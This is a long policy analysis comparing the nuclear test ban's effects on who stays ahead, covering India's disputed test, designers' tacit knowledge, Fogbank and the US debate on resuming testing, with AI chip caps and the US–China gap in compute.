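The depths of the shafts provide a rough check on Santhanam's argument. Engineers compare buried explosions by dividing depth by the cube root of yield. The thermonuclear device was about 230 metres down and the fission weapon about 150. With the official yields of 45 and 12 kilotons, 230 ÷ ∛45 and 150 ÷ ∛12 both come to about 65, so in identical rock the larger explosion should have left a similar but larger mark. Greater depth therefore cannot explain why its mark was smaller. Either the rock differed substantially, as the officials said, or the yield was lower.

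Both sides had something to gain. Santhanam wanted India to stay free to test and opposed signing the treaty. Officials had a deterrent and their own reputations to protect. The full data from the radioactive samples could probably settle the dispute, but India has not released it. Until it does, India's thermonuclear weapons remain the clearest case of a capability that the ban, or India's own moratorium, left in doubt.

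The doubt matters because India tested a missile with multiple warheads in March 2024, and such missiles work best when the warheads are light and powerful. If the 1998 device failed, India must choose between reliable small fission warheads and more powerful ones that may not work. India has still built an arsenal, which Kristensen and Korda estimate had about 190 warheads in January 2026.

### Pakistan and North Korea

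Pakistan responded to India's nuclear tests with its own within weeks and has not tested since. It had about 170 warheads in January 2026, nearly as many as India. Those few tests gave it weapons that India has to take seriously, which was most of what it wanted. But Western officials have long said that China gave Pakistan a bomb design that China had already tested, which would have given Pakistan some of the benefit of China's test experience.

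North Korea went further, because it kept testing. Its first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, though it had reportedly told China to expect about four. Most outside estimates put its sixth, in September 2017, above 100 kilotons, and North Korea said it had exploded a hydrogen bomb. That yield makes a simple fission bomb very unlikely, but it does not prove that the device was a two-stage weapon.

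North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough fissile material for at least 90. Its progress suggests that the ban on explosions holds back states that obey it. A newcomer can learn a great deal from a short series of tests, and India gave up that opportunity when it stopped testing after two days.

### Comparing the outcomes

The table below compares the eight declared nuclear powers on the variety of their designs, the confidence they can place in those designs and the size of their arsenals. The first two are judgements from public evidence. The arsenal sizes come from Kristensen and Korda, except for the American figure, which comes from Kristensen and colleagues.

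| State | Tests | Design variety | Confidence | Warheads, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | Very wide; new warheads stay close to tested designs | High | About 3,700 |
| Russia | 715 | Very wide; recent warheads secret | Probably high | About 4,400 |
| France | 210 | Two main types, with successors | High near its last tests | About 290 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | One type, with a replacement in development | High, with American help | Ceiling of 260 |
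| China | 45 | Several tested types | High for those types | About 620 |
| India | 3 | Fission weapons; thermonuclear type in dispute | Mixed | About 190 |
| Pakistan | 2 | Mainly fission weapons | Good for simple designs | About 170 |
| North Korea | 6 | Claims fission and thermonuclear weapons | Uncertain | About 60 |

Arsenal size has little to do with the number of tests. Pakistan has 85 warheads for every test it conducted, while France has fewer than two. States with more testing experience have not gained warheads relative to the others. Since the Cold War, the United States and Russia have dismantled thousands of warheads, while China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have built more. But the United States and Russia together still hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads.

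Test experience matters much more for the variety of warheads a state can build. When the United States wants a new warhead, it can draw on designs from a thousand past tests, an option India lacks. But this gap already existed in 1996, and the ban mostly preserved it. There is little sign that simulation has widened it much, because the experienced states have stayed close to the designs they had tested.

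The gap in confidence has probably grown. American laboratories know far more about how their warheads work and age than they did in 1996, and they can check what they learn against old tests. India has faster computers too, but almost no past tests to check their results against. Ghose was therefore more accurate about the value of test archives than about the weapons that would come from them.

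None of this isolates the effect of the ban. The United States requested $27.4 billion for its weapons programme in 2027, and that much money would have given it an advantage under any rules. Strategy also affects what states build. China had the technology to put several warheads on one missile by the early 1980s but did not deploy such a missile until 2014, so a state's failure to build something is weak evidence that it could not. Secrecy hides most of what Russia and China have done with their simulations. Britain and Pakistan both had help that their own test totals do not reflect.

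Nobody can observe the same 30 years without a test ban, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Without a ban, India and Pakistan could have tested more and, relative to what they had, improved faster than the older powers. But the United States and Russia could have tested too, with better instruments and more experience, and they might have built the X-ray lasers and miniature warheads that Holum said were out of reach. India might then have been further behind even with a thermonuclear weapon it trusted.

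## Interviews with weapon designers and cases of lost skill

American laboratories can check their calculations against a thousand past tests, but they need people who can interpret the results, and those people are retiring. A designer who was 30 at the last American test, in September 1992, is now about 64. If some of their skill is lost when these designers retire, a ban on testing could slowly weaken the most experienced states, which is the opposite of what India feared.

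In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, published a year before the test ban opened for signature, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented" if all design work stopped for perhaps two generations. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, equations or drawings, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Tacit knowledge can die out if nobody practises it and no newcomer learns it from those who did. After such a break, a state could make nuclear weapons again, but it would have to work out much of the job afresh, even with the old documents.

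### What the designers said about judgement

Between April 1989 and December 1991, the two researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore. MacKenzie lists them in the version of the paper he reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The interviews were unclassified, so they covered how designers worked but not the features of any weapon. The United States was still testing, so the interviewees knew how tests helped them but could only guess at the effects of a permanent ban.

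The weapon designers did not fully trust their own computer codes. A code could run to a million lines and still leave out "major pieces of physics", and designers thought a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. Tests also gave them limited information, because instruments placed where they most wanted them would have stopped the bomb from working. Instead, they mostly measured the combined result of everything that happened inside. Several models could fit that result, and designers might not notice that one was wrong until somebody used it on a different weapon.

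Designers filled the gap with judgement about which parts of a code to believe and how much an ageing component or a temperature change would matter. One designer had tried to write this down in a classified textbook but failed, explaining, "It's too dynamic." Newcomers learned it by working beside senior designers. Even a recruit with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The interviewees estimated that the country had only 50 to 70 fully experienced designers in the late 1980s.

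Factories depended on similar skills. For one cruise-missile warhead, workers had to judge when they had removed all the oxide from a metal surface, and no instrument did this as well as the human eye. For each weapon system, Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 requests a month to decide whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

People whose careers depended on testing had a reason to say that nothing could replace it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that some of this testimony was part of the campaign against a ban. Weapon scientists also disagreed among themselves. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, heard the laboratory directors argue for more tests and invited three physicists who favoured a ban to answer them, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* One of the three, Ray Kidder, came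 from Livermore, and MacKenzie and Spinardi had interviewed him too.

### An earlier pause, and two attempts at copying

The study's best evidence of how a halt in testing affects designers comes from the voluntary three-year moratorium that began in 1958. Older interviewees remembered that staff relied more and more on the codes, especially as some senior people left. One said that "people start[ed] to believe the codes are absolutely true". When testing resumed, the laboratories tested how tritium decay affected boosting and found that they had severely underestimated the effect, which cast doubt on many weapons already in service.

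The designers had grown more confident without any new evidence, and a test then proved them wrong. The account relies on memories from about thirty years earlier, and the laboratories believe they now understand that fault. But the interviewees also considered the weapons of 1958 more forgiving than modern ones.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also studied states that tried to copy the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed diagram and description. Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, said they had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain took five years, even with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos.

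Much of that time went into building the industry to produce plutonium, so the delays make tacit knowledge seem more important than it was. A stronger objection is that every country after the United States appears to have succeeded with its first test. A long halt would therefore probably not stop a capable state from making a basic bomb again. The state would be more likely to lose the ability to judge a compact boosted weapon, where small changes matter more.

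MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that anyone starting again would know the task was possible, and that some of the relevant skills survive in civilian nuclear power and in work with conventional explosives. Later writers have made the claim more modest. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, its institutions and what people think the weapons are for.

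### How the laboratories rebuilt their confidence

Gusterson, one of two anthropologists who studied the laboratories from the inside, drew on fieldwork at Livermore for *Nuclear Rites* (1996), which described nuclear tests as rites of passage. According to MIT Technology Review's review of the book, scientists who overcame the huge technical obstacles to a test also convinced themselves that competent people could control the weapons. On this account, tests gave designers both data and a feeling of mastery, which might or might not have been justified.

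Gusterson told MIT News in 1996 that the test ban treaty had split Livermore by generation. Older scientists still thought that bombs had to be tested by exploding them, while younger ones were more open to simulation. The split alone doesn't show whether the older scientists knew something the younger ones had never had the chance to learn, or simply valued the work that had made their careers.

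Laura McNamara arrived at Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent six years there as a researcher and participant-observer. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006) describes a laboratory that had barely recruited since testing stopped. Between 1993 and 1996 it hired about 115 scientists and engineers and lost more than 400. Los Alamos staff were scanning drawings and reports, and colleagues at Sandia, the engineering laboratory, were filming veterans talking about old projects. One afternoon she watched a retired scientist annotate measurements from a 1980s test. "This is all in my head," he told her. He knew which measurements to distrust, and someone without test experience might not.

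In her view, written records alone could not replace such people, because a memo or drawing had made sense to a group preparing a particular test, and that group no longer existed. The laboratories had more success with teaching. In the late 1990s, designers at Los Alamos created TITANS, a classified two-year course in which each trainee wrote a thesis and defended it before senior designers. One young physicist on the course worked closely with two of the laboratory's most respected designers and told McNamara, "I'm learning the lore."

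During the Cold War, military planners trusted designers because their weapons had exploded as promised. After 2000, the laboratories increasingly based their confidence in the weapons on quantifying margins and uncertainties. This required designers to say what they did not know and gave statisticians more influence at Los Alamos.

By 2006, McNamara found the American weapons programmes "remarkably healthy", and she thought MacKenzie and Spinardi had underestimated how well the community could renew itself. She has good evidence on recruitment, motivation and the government's trust, but much less on whether the new designers' predictions were correct. One senior designer worried about this. He said nuclear tests had shown who was competent, and he wondered who would "certify the experts" now. McNamara was also writing from Sandia, so she was not a detached critic.

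Training can also cause political trouble. In 1998 Sandia planned a flight test of a guidance system for a nuclear bomb and described it as an exercise to keep its engineers' skills sharp. Critics accused Sandia of evading Congress's limits on weapon design, and Sandia cancelled the project. This seems hard to avoid, because an exercise realistic enough to maintain design skill will look a lot like designing a new weapon.

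Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to how it keeps, protects and teaches knowledge about weapons. This work includes a research centre that collects old data and explains its context to current users.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76 submarine warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s and needed more in 2000, when NNSA began refurbishing the warhead. GAO found that by then the government had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The government had also dismantled the production plant, except for a pilot facility that could make small quantities.

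NNSA recognised the risk. It planned to open a new plant at its Y-12 site in Tennessee by March 2005, practise in the pilot facility in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. The new plant started about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot facility stopped after 2003 when NNSA moved the money elsewhere. It resumed in 2004, but the staff did less than planned. NNSA also put the substitute aside, because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy preferred Fogbank too, because it had a record in nuclear tests and simulations at the time could not prove that the substitute would behave the same way.

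In March 2007 NNSA found problems in its final batches of the new material. It began an emergency effort called Code Blue, but the first refurbished warhead still slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

The new Fogbank turned out to be too clean, according to the popular website Historic Mysteries, because the modern cleaning process removed an important impurity that the original had contained. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, also gives the impurity as the explanation and cites a 2009 article in Los Alamos's weapons journal.

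The original makers had not recorded that the impurity mattered, probably because they did not know. If so, Fogbank differs slightly from the cases MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, because retired workers could not have passed on a fact they had never noticed. They only partly understood the process, but it produced good material as long as they kept repeating it.

The episode cost $69 million, according to GAO. NNSA spent $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on developing the substitute and $24 million on keeping its assembly plant in Texas ready during the delay. The total was a little over 2 per cent of the $2.9 billion that NNSA then expected the whole refurbishment to cost.

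GAO put most of the blame on management, because the delay in starting the new plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning mattered at least as much as the loss of trained workers. The problem would have existed even under better managers, though they would have found it sooner.

Supporters of new warheads cited Fogbank as evidence that the United States could not maintain the old ones forever. Nuclear Watch New Mexico concluded instead that the existing programmes could recover lost knowledge once somebody gave the work priority. The case also supplies some of the best evidence for stockpile stewardship. During the years in which the factory lost the ability to make Fogbank, simulations improved so much that by 2007 Los Alamos expected to certify the substitute by the end of 2009, without a nuclear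 test.

### Competence and untested confidence

A full training course and a signed certificate do not show whether designers are competent or have the false confidence of 1958–61. One way to find out is to ask them to predict a result they have not seen, from either a new subcritical experiment or an old explosion whose measurements the team has never used.

Suppose a team predicts the results of 20 experiments, giving for each a range that it considers 90 per cent likely to contain the result. About 18 of the results should fall within their ranges. If only 12 do, the team is underestimating its uncertainty, and its warheads have less margin relative to that uncertainty than it believes. The exercise would be more convincing if a second laboratory made its own predictions separately, and if the designers were too young to have heard how the old tests turned out.

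It also matters whether anyone is willing to refuse to certify a weapon. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, one of them warned that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington. Some protection comes from having a reviewer who did not work on the design and would not suffer for rejecting it.

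None of these checks covers boosting in a new or altered primary, so a team could predict every permitted experiment correctly and still get a changed warhead's yield wrong. The laboratories also publish too little for outsiders to compare today's designers with those who took part in nuclear tests.

### What a freeze preserves and what it erodes

A measurement from 1985 is still useful if someone kept it and can interpret it, but most of the senior designers from that year have retired. A freeze on testing therefore preserves the leader's advantage in data but gradually erodes its advantage in experience. Followers lose experienced people too, but a state that has conducted only a few tests has fewer to lose. Eventually neither side has anyone who has tested a weapon, but the leader still has a thousand test results on file, compared with the follower's three.

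That is the extreme case. Stewardship has slowed the loss of skill in the United States by giving designers other work to practise on, and the American halt to testing has lasted 34 years, well short of the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested. Archived data can also lose some of their value when the last person who knows their faults is gone.

Recorded knowledge is also much easier for a spy to copy than a designer's judgement. In 1999 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that the American laboratories were building a computer network so complete that its theft would expose virtually every American weapon design secret. McNamara reports that the database never existed, and that worries about security weakened the laboratories' efforts to store knowledge electronically. This left more of the knowledge in people's heads, where it was harder to steal but the laboratories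 were more likely to lose it.

How fast skill fades depends on what the agreement forbids. The test ban removed the only full check on designers' judgement but left them plenty of other work to practise on. The wider ban India proposed would have stopped some of that practice too, and would probably have eroded the leaders' skill faster. An equal cap on AI chips would erode researchers' skill more slowly than either ban, if they could keep running AI experiments within the limit.

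## Expert judgement on resuming tests: who would gain

If the test ban preserves an American lead, the United States should expect to lose by ending it. This point was mostly theoretical until 29 October 2025, when President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He was due to meet President Xi in Busan hours later. Over the next year, American experts argued publicly about who would learn most from new explosions.

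### From the announcement to October 2026

At first nobody was sure what Trump meant. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion, and the United States regularly flies its own missiles. On 31 October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "resuming testing". Two days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would conduct any nuclear explosion, said the tests would be "noncritical explosions" involving the other parts of a weapon. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, took this to mean subcritical experiments, in CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*

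President Putin met his Security Council on 5 November. His defence minister, Andrei Belousov, called for immediate preparations for full-scale tests on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, according to The Barents Observer. AP's *Putin tells officials to submit plans for possibly resuming nuclear tests* (2025) reported that Putin asked only for proposals and repeated that Russia would test only if the United States tested first.

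In February 2026 the American government gave a different explanation of "equal basis". DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, said Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese nuclear tests. He accused Russia of supercritical tests, in which a chain reaction briefly sustains itself, and China of carrying out the June 2020 explosion and preparing for larger ones. It was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its test ban obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China's foreign ministry replied that Washington was fabricating excuses to resume its own tests (Zhou (2026), in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*). Russia also denies testing.

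Since then the United States has done little that looks like preparing for a nuclear explosion. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported in April that the 2027 budget request had no line item for one. On 30 September, NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada that mimicked the kind of muffled nuclear test American officials accuse China of hiding (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). By early October the administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball said on 9 October that no state was openly violating the ban and that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations.

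### How good is the evidence of secret tests?

The public case against China depends mostly on a weak seismic signal, which the State Department estimates corresponds to about 10 tons of TNT. If China muffled the explosion in a cavity, the true yield was larger. To allow for this, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), by Philipp Rombach of the German research institute SWP, multiplies the 10 tons by 20 to 40 and gets 200 to 400 tons. Rombach then argues that a yield this high points to a nuclear explosion, because lawful experiments are smaller. This argument is partly circular, since the yield is only that high if China was hiding something.

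The monitoring network recorded two events 12 seconds apart. Rombach thinks the second may have been the cavity collapsing, while Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, suggests there may have been two detonations. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026) quotes CTBTO coordinates that place the events nearly 60 kilometres apart. If the coordinates are accurate, the second event cannot have been a collapse at the site of the first, but positions calculated from such faint signals are rough. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test on that day, though China would have tried to hide the visible traces too. American officials say they have other information but have not published it.

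The accusation against Russia is even harder to check. Acton (2025) explains in *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It* that supercritical and subcritical experiments use similar and perhaps identical equipment, so a rival may see an experiment taking place without knowing whether it was supercritical.

### What each state would learn

In *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, Gregory Kulacki (2025) of the Union of Concerned Scientists gives the basic argument for why China would gain most. He argues that designers learn less from each further test, so China, which has run 45, has more to learn from the next one than a state that has run over a thousand.

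For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose all tests are equally informative and a designer's uncertainty shrinks with the square root of their number, as it does when averaging repeated measurements. If each state conducted ten more tests, its uncertainty would fall by the fraction 1 − √(n ÷ (n + 10)), where n is the number it has already conducted.

| State | Past tests counted | Fall in uncertainty after ten more |
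|---|---|---|
| United States, all tests | 1,030 | 0.5% |
| United States, modern weapon types only | 150 | 3.2% |
| Russia | 715 | 0.7% |
| China | 45 | 9.5% |
| India | 3 | 52% |

Supporters of testing object that most old American tests reveal little about today's weapons, so the second row uses JASON's 1995 count of about 150 tests of modern types. China still gains three times as much as the United States, even with all 45 Chinese tests counted as relevant. Real tests are not equally informative, and one aimed at an unanswered question may be worth more than fifty others.

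The table also shows that India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested far less than China, so China's short test record cannot be the whole reason it would gain from testing. China stands out because it also has large laboratories, a fast-growing arsenal and a rivalry with the United States. Pifer says it could use tests to develop lighter and more sophisticated warheads for its long-range missiles. Rombach adds that tests could help it develop low-yield weapons for a war over Taiwan. Acton expects that a Chinese test would almost inevitably lead to an Indian test and then a Pakistani one. India could use its test to find out whether its disputed thermonuclear design works.

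Test totals may understate the American lead in data, because each American test may have yielded more. In 1988 Pifer accompanied an American team to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, where the hosts showed them a shaft about three feet wide. American shafts were typically eight to ten feet wide, which left much more room for instruments. Rombach says China's instruments were also inferior. However, better instruments today would make each new Chinese or Russian test more valuable than the earlier ones.

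Several people who ran the American weapons programme think the United States would gain little from resuming tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, said in 2024 that America stood "to lose more" than its adversaries, according to Raw Story's *'Terrible idea': Trump adviser's plan for nukes sets off panic among experts*. Jill Hruby, who led Sandia and later NNSA, said very small tests would provide more information but that stewardship did not need it. Goodman and Mallin cite her view in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* and conclude that no nuclear power has less to gain from new tests, or more to lose, than the United States. Mallin helped negotiate the test ban.

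Kulacki suggests that American and Chinese laboratories may now be good enough to develop reliable new warheads without explosive tests, which would weaken everyone's argument. If China can do this, the ban protects less of the American lead than its defenders think. But the technical reviews up to 2012 found that such warheads needed explosive tests, and no state has publicly shown otherwise.

### The case for resuming

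Supporters of testing begin with the age of American weapons, some of which contain parts nearly 50 years old. Anderson and Trachtenberg, two former Pentagon policy officials, argue in *Why the US should resume testing its nuclear arsenal* that the laboratories' yearly certification is a human judgement and could be wrong. They say nobody would trust an emergency generator that had been certified but not fully tested for three decades.

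A generator's owner can run it every month, though, while a warhead can be exploded only once. A successful test would prove that one warhead worked, but not that others of its type would. A new programme could explode the oldest warheads, which the old programme rarely did, but it would need a fair number of tests to learn how common a fault was, and taking warheads apart is cheaper.

The argument for testing is harder to dismiss for new designs, because a president might want a weapon unlike any that the United States has tested. Schneider argues that tests of a few hundred tons would let designers check rebuilt primaries and even develop advanced thermonuclear weapons. He quotes Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, who said in 2012 that the laboratories had asked in 1995 for a limit somewhat below a kiloton so they could check that the first stage was working. The laboratories evidently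 thought at the time that such tests would be useful, even though they had the world's largest test archive.

Supporters of resuming tests also doubt that Russia and China observe zero yield. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said in The Washington Times (2026) that the United States is at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it alone obeys the ban. These supporters accept that a test ban affects who is ahead, but argue that a ban obeyed by only one side hurts that side.

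The harm from secret tests depends on their size. Acton thinks tests equivalent to fractions of an ounce of TNT would probably not help Russia or China build more effective weapons. Schneider replies that China's planned tests are far larger. He says a test of a few hundred tons could set off some low-yield weapons at full power, but concedes that such tests are less useful than high-yield ones.

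That concession means the ban still restricts a state that cheats, because China must keep its explosions small enough to hide. If the United States resumed testing openly, China could do the same and explode thermonuclear weapons at full yield. The United States could limit itself to small tests like the ones it alleges China has conducted, which is perhaps the most literal meaning of "equal basis". But it would have to rely on China to accept the same limit, after accusing China of violating the existing ban.

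Some arguments for testing have little to do with what a country would learn from it. According to Rombach, officials in Trump's first term discussed a test to force China into arms control talks, though experts and others in the White House soon dismissed the idea as impractical. Acton cites an advocate who wanted a test to show that the United States would not let Beijing, Moscow or Pyongyang intimidate it. Showing that China would learn more does not answer these arguments, because their supporters could accept that and still think the signal was worth sending.

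### What the experts' agreement is worth

Almost everyone who says China would gain most also supports the ban. They were writing for Americans who want to stay ahead, so they had good reason to present the ban as an American advantage. Stanford FSI's *Don’t Resume Nuclear Testing* warns that new tests would close "a nuclear weapons knowledge gap that favors the United States". Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, says the United States has maximised its power through a system that prohibits widespread testing.

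Ban supporters describe the ban differently to diplomats. A joint statement by campaign groups to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, published as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), says the ban constrains "the ability of all parties" to develop new weapons. Both descriptions can be true, because a rule that stops everyone from advancing also keeps whoever was ahead in the lead.

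Critics of the ban abroad have made the same point as a complaint. Kulacki heard it in Beijing in 2002 from a scientist who had played a key role in China's tests. The scientist told his colleagues that the two superpowers wanted to stop testing to lock in their advantage over China. Agreement between people with opposite interests is some evidence for the point. But they may all be reasoning from the same test totals, and nobody has published an estimate of what a particular new Chinese test would add.

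Governments' behaviour fits the claim only loosely. If China expected to gain so much from testing, it might quietly welcome an American test as an excuse for its own, but it condemns the idea. It may care more about stability, or about keeping India from testing, than about better warhead data. The Trump administration evidently does not accept that the United States benefits from the current ban, but a year after the announcement it had not tested.

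### Time to a test and time to an advantage

Official American estimates of how long it would take to carry out a test depend on the test's purpose. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) gives three, and the table applies them to a decision made in January 2027.

| Purpose of the test | Preparation | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Political signal, with a very simple test | 6–10 months | July–November 2027 |
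| Solving a complex problem in an existing weapon, with full instruments | 24–36 months | January 2029–January 2030 |
| Developing a new capability | Up to 60 months | By January 2032 |

The first estimate assumes that the government waives some safety and environmental rules and supplies extra money. In October 2025, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* still gave the same figures for the simple and the fully instrumented test. Those figures may now be optimistic. NNSA has not requested separate funding for test readiness since 2010, according to CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*. Anderson and Trachtenberg say the infrastructure and know-how have atrophied. Scheber (2025) wants the government to restore the ability to conduct a fully instrumented test within two years.

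Russia could probably test sooner than the United States. Belousov said Novaya Zemlya could be ready at short notice, and satellite images from August 2025 show activity at a tunnel complex there. An expert quoted by TWZ said the quickest method would be to drive a warhead into an existing tunnel and seal it, but this would produce no new data and might leak radioactive material. The expert guessed that a fully instrumented test would take several months, possibly six or more. China has been drilling vertical shafts, digging tunnels and laying cables for instruments at Lop Nur, but there is no reliable public estimate of how soon it could test. Acton thinks Russia, China or North Korea might test before the United States was ready.

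Turning a test into a military advantage takes years. Designers have to analyse the data, change the weapon and, if it lies outside their experience, probably test it several more times before factories can build it. Even the W87-1, which needs no test, will take well over ten years from its selection in 2018 to its first deliveries. Breakout time in the nuclear case is therefore probably five years or more, and for a new American warhead it could exceed ten.

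Rivals could respond to an open test with their own within months, long before the first state had a better weapon. Because rivals have so long to respond, states are less tempted to leave the ban. The treaty's required six months' notice gives rivals little extra time, because preparing a useful test takes longer than that.

Secret tests shorten the response window, because other states do not know they need to respond. The United States did not publicly allege the Chinese explosion of June 2020 until February 2026, more than five and a half years later. That delay is longer than the Department of Energy's estimate of the time needed to prepare a test of a new capability. American officials had voiced general suspicions about Lop Nur since 2019, so they may have had more warning than the public. India may have had less warning than the United States, though it would have at least as much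 reason to worry about better Chinese warheads.

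## Measurements and models of AI progress under equal chip limits

After the last tests, weapon designers kept their know-how but could no longer try it out in a nuclear explosion, whereas AI researchers under an equal chip cap would still have chips to use theirs on. The resulting gap between leader and follower would depend on how much hardware each side starts with and how quickly the follower can copy or rediscover the leader's methods. Researchers have rough counts of the hardware and some data on what past discoveries required, but they have mostly models built on assumptions for the contest between leader and follower.

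### Where the comparison with the test ban breaks down

The test ban reduced nuclear explosions to zero, so better methods could not get more out of them, and designers could use their know-how only for work such as simulation, repair and cautious redesign. A chip cap still allows chips to run, so AI developers can use the know-how they retain to get more out of the chips they are permitted.

However, the AI follower has a remedy that India lacked, because a chip cap still allows it to run AI experiments. It can repeat published results and look for the leader's unpublished methods through its own experiments. No state today can lawfully build a test archive like the American one, because that would take hundreds of nuclear explosions.

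This remedy is weaker if the cap is very low. Suppose the leader once spent three months training a model on 10 units of compute. A follower capped at 2 units would need 15 months to repeat the run, using all its chips. It would probably not try, so the leader's records of its largest runs would be something like a test archive. The leader would also keep the models from those runs, which could help with its later research.

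An equal cap may also require the leader to give up much more hardware than the follower. A cap at the follower's level would force the leader to scrap, sell or switch off most of its chips, whereas the test ban didn't require the United States to give up any warheads.

### An example with invented numbers

The leader has 10 units of compute and an algorithmic efficiency of 3. The follower has 2 units and an efficiency of 1. In the table, effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency.

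| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 × 3 = 30 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 15 to 1 | 28 |
| Equal cap of 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 to 1 | 4 |
| Equal cap of 10, which the follower fills | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3 to 1 | 20 |
| Equal cap of 10, but nobody sells the follower chips | 10 × 3 = 30 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 15 to 1 | 28 |

Without a cap, the leader's 15 to 1 advantage combines a fivefold advantage in hardware with a threefold advantage in methods. An equal cap of 2 removes the hardware advantage and narrows the gap to 3 to 1, all of it due to know-how.

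Whether the efficiency gap grows or shrinks depends on how fast each side's methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so a threefold efficiency advantage amounts to a lead of roughly one year. If both sides improve threefold a year, the ratio stays at 3 to 1. If both obey the cap but the leader improves fourfold a year and the follower threefold, the ratio is more than 5 to 1 after two years.

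### The American and Chinese hardware gap

Analysts often express compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would together have the same peak arithmetic speed. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up four sources and estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

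| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague separately estimated how much compute China's AI models would need and got nearly the same total. ChinaTalk still claims the figure is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

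The research group Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If both figures describe roughly the same stock, the five companies had about 14 million, or five times what China could use. This comparison counts some chips on both sides, because Chinese companies rent some American-owned chips. If China's total excludes chips abroad, the ratio rises to nearly eight to one.

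The gap in new production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei is short of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor, and American export controls keep its manufacturing partner from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch does not expect Huawei to catch up by 2030. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, but Epoch's production forecasts also show a large American lead.

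The effect of an equal cap depends heavily on its level. At 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the five American companies would together give up about four-fifths of their chips, and China would give up none. At 14 million, neither side would give up any, and China could add more than 11 million. Adding that many would take about 13 years if China had to rely on Huawei at its 2026 rate of output. Export controls could therefore keep the hardware unequal under a formally equal treaty, as they did when Russia's weapons laboratories wanted American supercomputers.

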